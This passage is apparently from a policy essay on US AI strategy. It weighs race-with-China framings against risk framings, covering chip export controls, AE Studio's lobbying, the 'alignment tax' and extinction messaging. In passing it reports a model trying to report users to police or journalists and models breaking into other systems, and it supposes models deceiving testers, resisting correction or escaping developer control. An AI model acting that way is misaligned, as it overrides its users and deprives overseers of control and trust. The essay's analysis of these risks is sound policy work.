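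The memo recommends several government "moonshot" programs at once, modeled on the Manhattan Project. One would put a cluster of AGI computers on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge. The National Security Council would also prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turned against America. The memo covers theft and sabotage in some detail but never mentions alignment. The only AGI effort it describes as meant to be "safe and controllable" is a Chinese institute's. Leaving out alignment is a serious omission in a plan for winning, because a government that built AGI first and then lost control of it would not gain an advantage.

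The last part of the argument is that China would not match American restraint. Amodei writes that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful." If a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. In a debate that the Belfer Center describes in *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending rapid acceleration argued that falling behind was the most dangerous risk, so America could not wait for proper legislation.

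If politicians tell Americans that AI is dangerous, voters may demand a slowdown, but their votes can slow only American laboratories.

That is the strongest reason to avoid a risk message, but fear of AI can also lead to policies that slow China or barely delay America, such as export controls and better protection against theft. Aschenbrenner himself fills his essay with frightening predictions to argue for these policies. The argument also applies only to restraint by one side, not to limits that China would accept too, although supporters doubt that such limits are achievable.

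### Hegseth on speed and alignment

In the Department of War's (2026) strategy for military AI, a memo dated January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted the military to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers in testing and evaluation were now "operational risks."

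Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by whether the AI works. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on missions. But most of his targets are about speed, and people tend to focus on what their superiors measure.

People who quote Hegseth's sentence about alignment often leave out its context. He was writing about how soldiers and staff should use AI, and he didn't define alignment or mention AGI. If a model that drafts supply reports makes mistakes, someone can correct them, and waiting two years for a perfect model may well do more harm than the mistakes would. It would be much harder to argue that waiting is worse if the system could resist correction.

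Official policy has since put more weight on control. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a later presidential memo that requires military AI to be reliable, robust, controllable and steerable to the commander's intent. A model that met this standard would be fairly well aligned, even if the Pentagon used a different term.

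### Two meanings of winning

These officials and writers all want America to win, but they disagree about what winning means. For some, it means reaching AGI before China does. They argue that AGI would be so powerful that getting it first would matter more than anything else, so the United States should deny China what it needs to build AGI, especially advanced chips.

For others, winning means that most of the world uses American technology. In the White House's announcement of the Action Plan (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio welcomed the plan as a way to ensure that the world continues to "run on American technology." Sacks and Nvidia are the best-known supporters of this view. On this view, chips are much like aircraft or software, so selling more of them is a way to win.

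Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of victory: military, diplomatic, economic and cultural. Tight control of the technology would help with the first two, and spreading it would help with the last two. Leicht notes that many on the right saw President Biden's limits on chip exports as a way to win the race, and that Sacks then abandoned the limits for the same stated reason. This seems to support his conclusion that the phrase "winning the race" gives policymakers little guidance.

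A country could also lead in diffusion, the spread of AI into use, and still lose the race to AGI. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, is certain that America will win on diffusion. But in the Washington Examiner's *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, he argues that reaching AGI will depend on other things, including new kinds of algorithms and a better understanding of the physical world. He worries that Silicon Valley is neglecting both, and wants the federal government to organize a national effort.

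To win the AI competition, *America's AI Action Plan* aims to drive adoption of American AI around the world while preventing adversaries from "free-riding," according to its official summary. The government would export the "full AI technology stack," from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American alliance, and would deny advanced computing power to adversaries.

Amodei had proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which he called an "entente strategy." A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and block its adversaries' access to key resources. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

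Both camps would sell American AI to friendly countries. They mainly disagree about whether to sell it to China too, and about how hard to try to stop other customers from passing the technology on.

### Chip exports from 2022 to December 2026

Chips are the obvious thing to control because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced processors, which are hard to make and can be counted. Algorithms are much harder to contain, and Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the essential ones in an hour-long phone call.

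Washington has changed direction repeatedly. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes one reversal in 2025, when the administration halted sales of the H20 chip and then allowed them again three months later. The table shows some of the main changes.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China | Withhold |
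| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion" framework limits how many chips most other countries can buy | Withhold |
| April 2025 | Trump halts sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy earlier limits | Withhold |
| May 2025 | Trump abandons Biden's framework | Sell |
| July 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales again | Sell |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government gets 25% of the revenue | Sell |
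| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries | Withhold |

Supporters of selling Nvidia's chips to China argue that Chinese developers who write software for the chips will continue to depend on them. They also argue that the sales pay for American research, while a ban gives the Chinese market to local rivals such as Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that export controls had failed partly because they spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

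The argument about dependence is weaker because the Chinese government understands it too. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, even though Washington was willing to allow the sales. Dependence gives America influence only if the customer doesn't use the time to develop a replacement.

Amodei rejects the case for selling chips to China altogether. He compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. His more useful argument is that every chip sold now would help China when it most needs the help. He believes that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI will probably fall within those years.

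If he is right about when AGI will arrive, his view of chip exports is probably right too. But if AGI is twenty years away, China will have time to develop its own chip supply, and America may have given up a large market for a temporary advantage. A person's view of chip exports should therefore depend heavily on when they expect AGI. Calling the competition a "race" obscures this, because the term implies a finish line but not how far away it is.

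Chip rental makes it harder for the US to sell advanced chips to allies while keeping them from China. As TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country. A data center in Southeast Asia might count as an American export success while a Chinese laboratory used it to train models.

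The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on November 16, 2026, saying that "rapid advancements in cloud computing" had made it easier for countries like China to get access to restricted chips, according to Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026). The rule, formally dated November 19, treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a license to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad. Data centers already serving them have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access, and shipments in transit when the rule appeared have until December 21, 2026 to arrive. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives these dates, citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and adds that the rule extends to five more countries.

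Strategy may not fully explain the timing. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the announcement came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that Nvidia supplies. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, a commentary for the conservative magazine National Review, treated the rule as one consequence of the scandal. He called it good and overdue news but wondered whether Beijing would retaliate. The announcement also came just before Trump's talks with President Xi Jinping, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted, so it could have helped in bargaining.

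SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Someone who thinks winning means reaching AGI first can regard that loss as necessary to deny China computing power, while someone who wants the world to run on American technology will see lost customers. Chinese labs may also adapt by training models at home and using overseas data centers only to run them.

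SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, meaning that the chips together consume more power than a large nuclear reactor produces. Critics of export controls can cite this as evidence that the controls don't work, and supporters can cite it as evidence that enforcement has been too weak. The figure also implies that estimates of China's computing power based only on legal sales would be much too low.

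The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of a commission on AI, calls for "calibrated export controls" but leaves open the central question of which shipments to China to allow. Its commissioners included executives from Nvidia and Anthropic, and both companies could accept the word "calibrated" even if they disagreed about every shipment.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

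One version of the argument is that a country far ahead of its rivals can be careful without falling behind, which should appeal to people who are mainly worried about losing control of AI.

Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need to pause for six months, at the moment of fastest progress, to make sure they could control what they were building. America would still be 18 months ahead of China after the pause if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it started with a two-month lead, which he expects no government would accept. He therefore wants America to build a "healthy lead" first and then use part of it for safety. Once it was clear that America would win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

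Amodei's version relies more on slowing China. Denying chips to authoritarian countries would give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. This is a good argument in principle, and it shows that someone can favor both competition with China and caution at home. But it works only if America knows it has a lead, the lead is large enough, and someone uses it to improve safety.

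The United States has misjudged its position before. Around 1960, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs helped show that the United States was ahead. The lead in AI could be harder to judge, because a laboratory can hide an algorithm more easily than an army can hide a missile base. An official who thinks the lead might be between three months and two years may plan for three months and never feel able to slow down.

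Theft makes this worse. Aschenbrenner believes that China could easily steal secrets, or even a finished model, from American laboratories, and a successful theft could wipe out the lead without Washington noticing. Supporters can reply that governments can improve both security and intelligence: Aschenbrenner wants to "lock down" the laboratories, and the Action Plan directs intelligence agencies to collect information about foreign frontier projects. Both steps would help, but neither can provide certainty about a secret program.

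Aschenbrenner says that a lead of only months might be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. This creates a problem for his own argument, because the more power each month of lead confers, the more frightening it is to give up six of them.

An American company's lead over China can be much longer than its lead over other American companies. Suppose the best American laboratory is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals but only a month ahead of the next American one. If it pauses alone for six months, its domestic competitors will pass it, and the country as a whole will not have slowed down. Amodei recognizes this and wants a common legal framework for companies within the democracies. His argument for a lead therefore depends on domestic regulation, which many people who talk about the race think would cause the US to lose.

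The last condition may be the hardest to meet. The Action Plan opens with a statement by Trump that America must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." A government with that goal has no obvious point at which it is far enough ahead to slow down. Hegseth's memo likewise says the US military already has a lead in adopting AI, and treats this as a reason to accelerate. Amodei concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected both measures he wanted, chip controls and judicious regulation. He wrote that before the November rule, which gave him some of the chip controls.

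Fear of a German atomic bomb was the original reason for the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but only one of the project's scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, but the precedent is still a discouraging one for AI, because people can easily find new reasons to continue a large project after the first one disappears.

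Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading laboratories, which would at least have given someone the authority to use the US lead over China to slow down for safety. The takeover has not happened, and private companies still decide when to train and release most models. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics.

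Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy is against America's security interests, mainly because he doubts that anyone could control the resulting AGI. If he is right, a two-year lead might not be enough. An official who promises to use a lead for safety should be able to say how large a lead would justify slowing down, and what developers would have to demonstrate before they sped up again. Aschenbrenner suggests two years for the first question, but neither he nor the White House has clearly answered the second.

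## The case for presenting safety as a competitive strength

Some people who worry about losing control of AGI also favor framing policy around competition, because they think officials will adopt safety measures sooner if the measures help America win. They argue that reliable AI systems are better products and more useful to the military, so the country can often make AI safer and still lead.

Safety advocates took a new interest in this argument after the November 2024 election because they had few allies in the Republican Party, which was about to take power. Earlier that year, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, had surveyed alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety. Fewer than 2% of respondents called themselves conservative.

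### What advocates told Republicans

Ten days after the election, AE Studio described its own lobbying in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024). Over several months, its staff had met representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think tank researchers. The staff argued that preventing AI from destroying humanity was conservative in the most basic sense, since it meant preserving what people already have. They also argued that an AGI nobody controlled would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AGI would, so America had to lead in alignment as well as capability. This approach, they wrote, "doesn't require slowing progress." They mainly proposed that government and industry run a joint alignment research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

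AE Studio reports that "technological supremacy and national security" consistently resonated with officials. But its staff usually began by explaining that researchers don't understand what happens inside the models, that more computing power keeps making them more capable, and that the laboratories are vulnerable to Chinese theft. Once officials had absorbed this, they started suggesting their own measures, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. They heard about danger and competition in the same meetings, so nobody can tell from this account which one moved them. AE Studio also acknowledges in a footnote that it had an interest in the outcome, because it does the kind of unconventional alignment research it wanted the government to fund.

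Other safety advocates got similar advice that winter. They were told to talk about specific threats to national security instead of extinction, and about benefits to consumers instead of limits on companies, and to look for measures that both sides already wanted, such as catching chip smugglers. Some of the advice went further and warned against proposing anything contrary to the new administration's security and economic interests, which would make it very hard to propose a slowdown.

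Dean Ball, who later worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, had a different reason to hope for more from Republicans. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024), he argued that Biden's approach had tied the dangers of AI to too many other causes. Federal guidance on AI risk, for example, advised companies to consult environmental groups, trade associations and affected communities about matters including equity and the planet. Ball thought this made it hard to concentrate on catastrophes and had convinced many Republicans that AI safety was a progressive cause. He argued that a Republican administration could instead hire good technical staff and work with the leading laboratories on a few major risks, though he did not predict that it would. He considered catastrophic risk a scientific concern, "not a cause for imminent strict regulation."

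The history of the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly supports him. Its mission changed along with its name, from advancing "the science of AI safety" to evaluating and enhancing American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* But the institute kept testing models under its new name. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with helping them find weaknesses in their defenses against misuse, as Egan, Michaels and Withers report in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

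Renaming the center seems to have protected its work but didn't attract much money. The center received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year, and the center's British counterpart was due to get $88 million for 2026.

### When safety pays for itself

Whether alignment slows developers down depends on the size of the "alignment tax", which is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. AE Studio argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that this tax can be negative, because some safety work makes a system more useful.

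The best example supporting this case is training on human feedback. A newly trained language model predicts how a text will continue, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, many times over. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. The resulting assistant follows instructions better and produces less toxic text. Anthropic found in 2022 that such training made its large models more capable, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) became less capable. All the leading laboratories adopted the method, including some that, in AE Studio's view, hardly care about alignment.

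This is a good reason to reject the idea that safety always requires giving something up. But people who replied to AE Studio's essays found several problems with relying on this argument.

The alignment tax can't be negative if it is defined as the cost of the cheapest aligned system with a given level of ability minus the cost of the cheapest system of any kind with that ability. Aligned systems are a subset of all systems, so the cheapest aligned one can't cost less than the cheapest overall. On this definition, training with human feedback was a discovery that made good assistants cheaper for everyone, including developers who reward helpful answers and ignore harmful ones.

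AE Studio replied that some techniques inherently improve both safety and ability. That may persuade a company to adopt one. But the stricter definition matters more in a race, because a rival can keep the profitable part of the safety work and skip the rest.

Another problem is that a system able to behave well may not do so. Anthropic's 2022 paper described aligned behavior as "just another capability," which is reasonable for a chatbot still learning to follow instructions. But a superintelligent system would know how to behave well and might choose not to once people could no longer stop it. Better customer service from today's models is weak evidence about that risk.

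Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, later gave ten more examples in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). They include work on training models to criticize wrong answers and to check their own reasoning, which made them better at mathematics. Some of the examples use the word "alignment" loosely. In one, a model generates many solutions to a planning problem, then combines and refines them. This makes it a better planner, but has no obvious bearing on whether it would accept correction. Another example is a way to limit how much a model forgets during training on human feedback. This reduces an alignment tax, but doesn't show that the tax is negative.

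Rosenblatt accepts that not every technique will pay for itself, and many of the most important safety measures are not techniques. Suppose a company finds signs that a finished model has been deceiving its testers, and needs three months to find out why. It will earn nothing from the model in that time, and a competitor may release one first. The investigation might lead to a better product, but the company has to accept the delay before it knows whether it will.

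### Measures that help the country but cost the company

The Center for a New American Security's report makes a better argument for costly measures. It describes risk management as "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it," mainly because a serious accident could turn the public against AI. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, although Three Mile Island killed nobody. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made the same comparison when a congressman asked him about trading safety against speed, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

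On this argument, safety can be worthwhile even when it slows development. Suppose an accident would set American AI back ten years, and three months of extra testing would reduce the chance of one by five percentage points. The testing would prevent an expected delay of six months (0.05 × 120 months), twice the time it takes. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone who cares only about the US lead could accept the reasoning.

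An individual company might not benefit from slowing down, because it would bear the whole cost of its own delay, while a public backlash would hurt its competitors too. Egan and colleagues recognize that competition will probably push laboratories to weaken their safeguards and disclose less. They cite Anthropic, which drew criticism for reporting that its Claude Opus 4 model, when encouraged to take initiative, often tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. In later tests, other companies' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test its models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because it might incur liability.

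This seems a strong argument for compulsory rules, because if safety helps the country but costs the company money, the country can't rely on companies to act voluntarily. The report supports such rules only in part. It recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers and that officials prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails. It also recommends emergency exercises and reviews after incidents.

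The report is less sympathetic to a pause. Egan and colleagues write that if policymakers and executives had halted development in response to a 2023 open letter, America would have "foregone transformative breakthroughs." But the letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which might only have postponed those breakthroughs. The report's argument about accidents also treats a catastrophe mainly as a setback to American AI. That is a poor way to think about losing control of AGI, because humanity might not survive to recover from it.

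In written testimony to the House committee on China, Beall (2025) used the competitive argument for ordinary AI but not for superintelligence. He described two races. The first is with China for commercial and military advantage, and he thinks America can win it. The second is between humanity and superintelligence, and it "cannot be won – only survived." He summed up his policy as "protect, promote, and prepare."

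Beall had explained this approach more fully a month earlier in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk to an audience that included AI engineers. To protect American technology, he wanted tighter security at the laboratories and a ban on publishing models above a certain capability level. He also wanted to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. To promote the technology, he proposed deregulation, exports and faster military adoption. His proposals for preparation included classified tests for loss of control, a treaty with China and, as a last resort, nationalization.

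He was more guarded with Congress. In his talk he had called for a "grand bargain" with China, but in his testimony he suggested a "narrow bilateral dialogue" after which "maybe there could be a deal," and he left out nationalization. Even so, he told a committee devoted to competing with China that one race was unwinnable, and gave its members a reason to accept limits that would require America to give something up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more optimistic at the same hearing. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said the United States could win the race to powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right.

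The same laboratories, chips and power plants serve both the race to sell AI and the race to build superintelligence, so deregulation intended to sell more American AI would also bring superintelligence closer. Beall warns against confusing the two races but doesn't explain how to speed up one without the other. A limit on the most dangerous capabilities might make that possible, if officials could agree on the limit and enforce it before a company crossed it.

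### What the competitive argument leaves out

AE Studio predicted in 2024 that a Republican government would not tolerate significant alignment taxes, so it looked for safety work that imposed none. Rosenblatt later took the same approach, proposing grants, computing credits and preference in government contracts for companies that adopted good alignment methods, "without penalizing nonadoption." These incentives could help, but a reckless developer could decline them and carry on.

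One critic who replied to *Making a conservative case for alignment* wrote that "Republicans are more flexible than reality." He would have bet at ten to one that Republicans would accept significant costs for safety before researchers found a negative alignment tax for systems dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe by themselves. An alignment tax is negative when making a system safer also makes it more capable.

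Events since then support the critic, at least about Republicans. In the fall of 2026 the administration gave frontier developers a deadline for hiring outside auditors, and it is reportedly close to requiring approval before release. The burden on developers is modest so far, and the companies' own reports of models breaking into other systems may have changed more minds than any lobbying. But an advocate who had ruled out every burdensome measure in 2024 would have been too pessimistic.

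Officials may also need a reason to act when safety conflicts with keeping the US lead. Someone who supports testing only because it makes American products more trustworthy has no obvious reason to hold back a model that fails a test but would beat a Chinese competitor. AE Studio can fairly reply that it did explain the danger, and that talking about competition helped it get a hearing. This approach works only if advocates raise the danger again when such a conflict comes up, and officials remember it.

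Programs can also drift from their purpose. Another reader who admired AE Studio's work worried that Congress might create a Manhattan Project for safety that then turned to building AGI, perhaps because its leader was more hawkish than expected. The Special Competitive Studies Project's plan for an AGI program left out alignment, which suggests that this worry is reasonable. A law could reduce the danger by reserving money for alignment and requiring separate reports on it, though a later Congress could change the law.

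The framing might also deepen a partisan divide. One reader argued that any appeal to a party's ideology would provoke the other party, and that safety advocates should stick to apolitical arguments. AE Studio replied that the issue was already becoming partisan, since many on the right had begun to see safety as a left-wing project to restrict technology. A self-described centrist who often votes for conservatives said that many on the right take "alignment" to mean making AI agree with the left-leaning companies that build it. He thought an AI that did what its user asked would be much easier to sell to them.

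AE Studio also adjusted its language for the left. The essay about military-grade engineering had appeared three days earlier on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, as *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025). Using two analogies for one argument isn't dishonest, and AE Studio made the same optimistic claim to conservatives and researchers. It would have been worse to tell the conservatives that safety requires no sacrifice and the researchers that it does.

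### Whether to talk about extinction

The most serious charge is that the competitive framing may mislead people. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, oppose hiding that fear behind more respectable concerns. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons:

- It is dishonest, and people notice when someone's arguments don't match their real worries.
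- It is probably unnecessary, because many officials will listen to the real worry.
- It leads to the wrong policies, since measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to start with familiar problems and work up to extinction.

Soares describes dinners where people worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid that self-improving AI, perhaps created within three years, would wipe out humanity. This shows that some officials already take seriously the alarming ideas that advocates try to shield them from. But politicians who have dinner with people worried about AI are not a random sample, and Soares doesn't report how many others reacted badly. Experiments that test different messages on similar audiences would be better evidence.

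His point about policy is stronger. An official who hears only about bioterrorism might reasonably require companies to filter dangerous biology out of their models, then consider the problem solved. The filtering would be useful but would do little to keep a superintelligent system under control.

The charge of dishonesty against AE Studio is only partly fair. It discussed loss of control with officials and wrote openly about extinction, so it was not hiding its concerns. Its claim that alignment doesn't require slowing down is more questionable. The critic who proposed the bet called this "wishful thinking and poor expectation management," because AE Studio had no good evidence that the research would be finished in time without a slowdown. AE Studio itself concedes that its ideas are more plausible if negative alignment taxes materialize, and an honest pitch to a senator would include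 that condition.

Someone who sincerely worries about both competition with China and human extinction can emphasize either without lying when speaking to an official. A fair test is whether the official would feel deceived on learning everything the speaker believed. The official probably would if the speaker talked only about trustworthy exports but expected America to need a long pause in AI development.

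### A conservative case without the race

Safety advocates can appeal to other conservative values. Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, spoke about AI at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025), he argues that superintelligence would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

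Miller mentioned extinction first but spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived, because he had found many people oddly unconcerned about extinction. He said that machines would take every job, families would depend on government payments, young people would prefer artificial partners to marriage, and AI tutors would teach children the values of Silicon Valley. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate.

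He rejected the race with China completely. He believed that the two countries are "racing off a cliff" and that each would have good reason to stop once it understood that. He wanted an immediate global shutdown of superintelligence development and a campaign to treat the people building it as evil.

In a later comment, *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, Miller explained that he talked to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and might talk to liberals about inequality. He fits his message to his audience as deliberately as AE Studio does. But his reasons, unlike AE Studio's, support a policy that would end America's lead, because it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first if marriage and religion are at stake.

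Miller reports that conservative media asked good questions and showed plenty of interest. AE Studio offers the same kind of evidence for the opposite approach. Miller's experience shows at least that a speaker can discuss AI with conservatives without promising victory over China.

Miller's approach has its own problems. He told the audience that almost everyone in AI understands that building superintelligence would be Russian roulette with the whole species, but many AI researchers think the risk is small. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who wanted to like the talk, objected that Miller had demonized much of the AI safety community along with the industry, which might lead his audience to dismiss the people who understand the technical problem best. Miller replied that moral stigma was the main power AGI's opponents had. Stigma may be effective at stopping a project, but it would make it harder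 to recruit engineers to inspect or secure one.

### How far the argument goes for five measures

The competitive argument works best for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. A thief who copies them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. But securing the weights doesn't prevent copying by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, testified to the House committee on China in April 2026 about Chinese developers copying American models this way. Companies therefore also have to watch for suspicious customers.

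Testing American models gives the government advance notice of what its adversaries will be able to do, a competitive benefit that advocates could cite more often. Testing gives this notice because, as Egan and colleagues point out, cheaper and foreign models usually gain an ability soon after the best models do.

Even slowing AGI development can serve national interests. One of AE Studio's readers noted that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and thought Republicans could accept a deal with China if it clearly benefited America and included ways to check compliance. But a government that expected to reach AGI first and safely would still have little reason to sign such a deal.

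| Measure | What the competitive argument supports | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Keeping China from getting a finished model almost for free | When security slows American researchers, or the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model |
| Government testing | Trustworthy exports, safer military use and early warning of rivals' abilities | When a model fails and fixing it would delay release |
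| Incident reporting | Learning from mistakes before an accident turns the public against AI | When a company that reports honestly looks worse than competitors that stay silent |
| Pre-release licensing | Preventing a disaster that would set the whole industry back, and perhaps replacing conflicting state rules | When the government would have to refuse a license while a Chinese competitor went ahead |
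| Negotiated slowdown | A verifiable deal that limits China too, especially if America might lose its lead | When officials think America can win, or when safety would require America to stop even without a deal |

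## The case for keeping risk at the centre

Presenting safety as a competitive strength stops working when safety would require a developer to hold back a model that a rival might release. Those who favor a risk framing think officials should prepare for that situation above all. They worry that a government that hears only about the gains from AGI will not build the means to stop a dangerous project. They also think talk of a race adds to the danger, because other countries hear it too.

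Any message that leaves out danger, including the promise of prosperity, raises the worry about omission. The worry about provocation applies mainly to the race framing, which is the subject of most of the research.

### How a defensive build-up becomes a race

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose the United States builds an enormous computing cluster only to avoid being dominated by China. Chinese officials can see the cluster but not the motive, so they build one too. American officials then cite the Chinese cluster as proof that the two countries were already racing.

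Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing would expose the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the competition might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI they had built. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because AI, unlike earlier weapons, could pursue goals of its own.

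Politicians who talk about a race usually assume that the leader will stay ahead, which makes it easy to forget that the leader can be overtaken. A country that goads its rival into trying harder becomes more likely to lose. How hard China is trying now is a separate question.

War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Two governments could each enter a crisis believing they would win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. Competition would also push armed forces to automate more decisions, leaving people less time to notice a mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

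Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, share Aschenbrenner's view that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to launch its own weapons. If so, the danger of war depends on what governments believe about AI as well as what AI can do.

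### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The case for racing needs both assumptions, because the United States could accept coming second if the advantage were not decisive, and China would have no reason to compete if its government didn't understand the advantage.

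But on these assumptions, an American project close to success would threaten China's survival. China might then risk a limited attack on American data centers and chip factories, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that risk:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case America has no need to race.
- China doesn't know how far America has got, which is unlikely because a project of this size would need conspicuous buildings, electricity and staff.
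- China thinks it can still win, in which case the race is close and America has no lead to spend on safety.

Theft creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the results of American AGI research, racing won't give America a lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race increase the risk of losing control of AI, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. For one country to gain a decisive lead, its AI would also have to improve very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. At that speed, a method that controlled last month's system might fail on this month's. It is therefore hard to believe that a superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent and still be easy for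 its developers to switch off.

Even if the developers kept control of superintelligence, a race to protect democracy could end up destroying it, because they might use the technology against their own country. A company, a project leader or a faction of the security services that commanded superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as America would have over China, which would make a coup much easier. A hurried and secret project would also give Congress little chance to set limits.

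The argument is strong against people who want a crash program to build superintelligence, but it doesn't refute everyone who talks about competition. Katzke and Futerman accept that America can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The argument also applies much less to someone who expects AGI to bring large but not decisive advantages, because China would then have less reason to attack, though that person also has less reason to hurry.

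Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing would make sense. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard a Chinese victory as being as bad as losing control, they will build it, because 10% is the smaller risk. A credible agreement with China could reverse that decision by reducing the chance that China builds it. The argument against racing therefore depends on whether such an agreement could work.

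### Whether both sides could hold back

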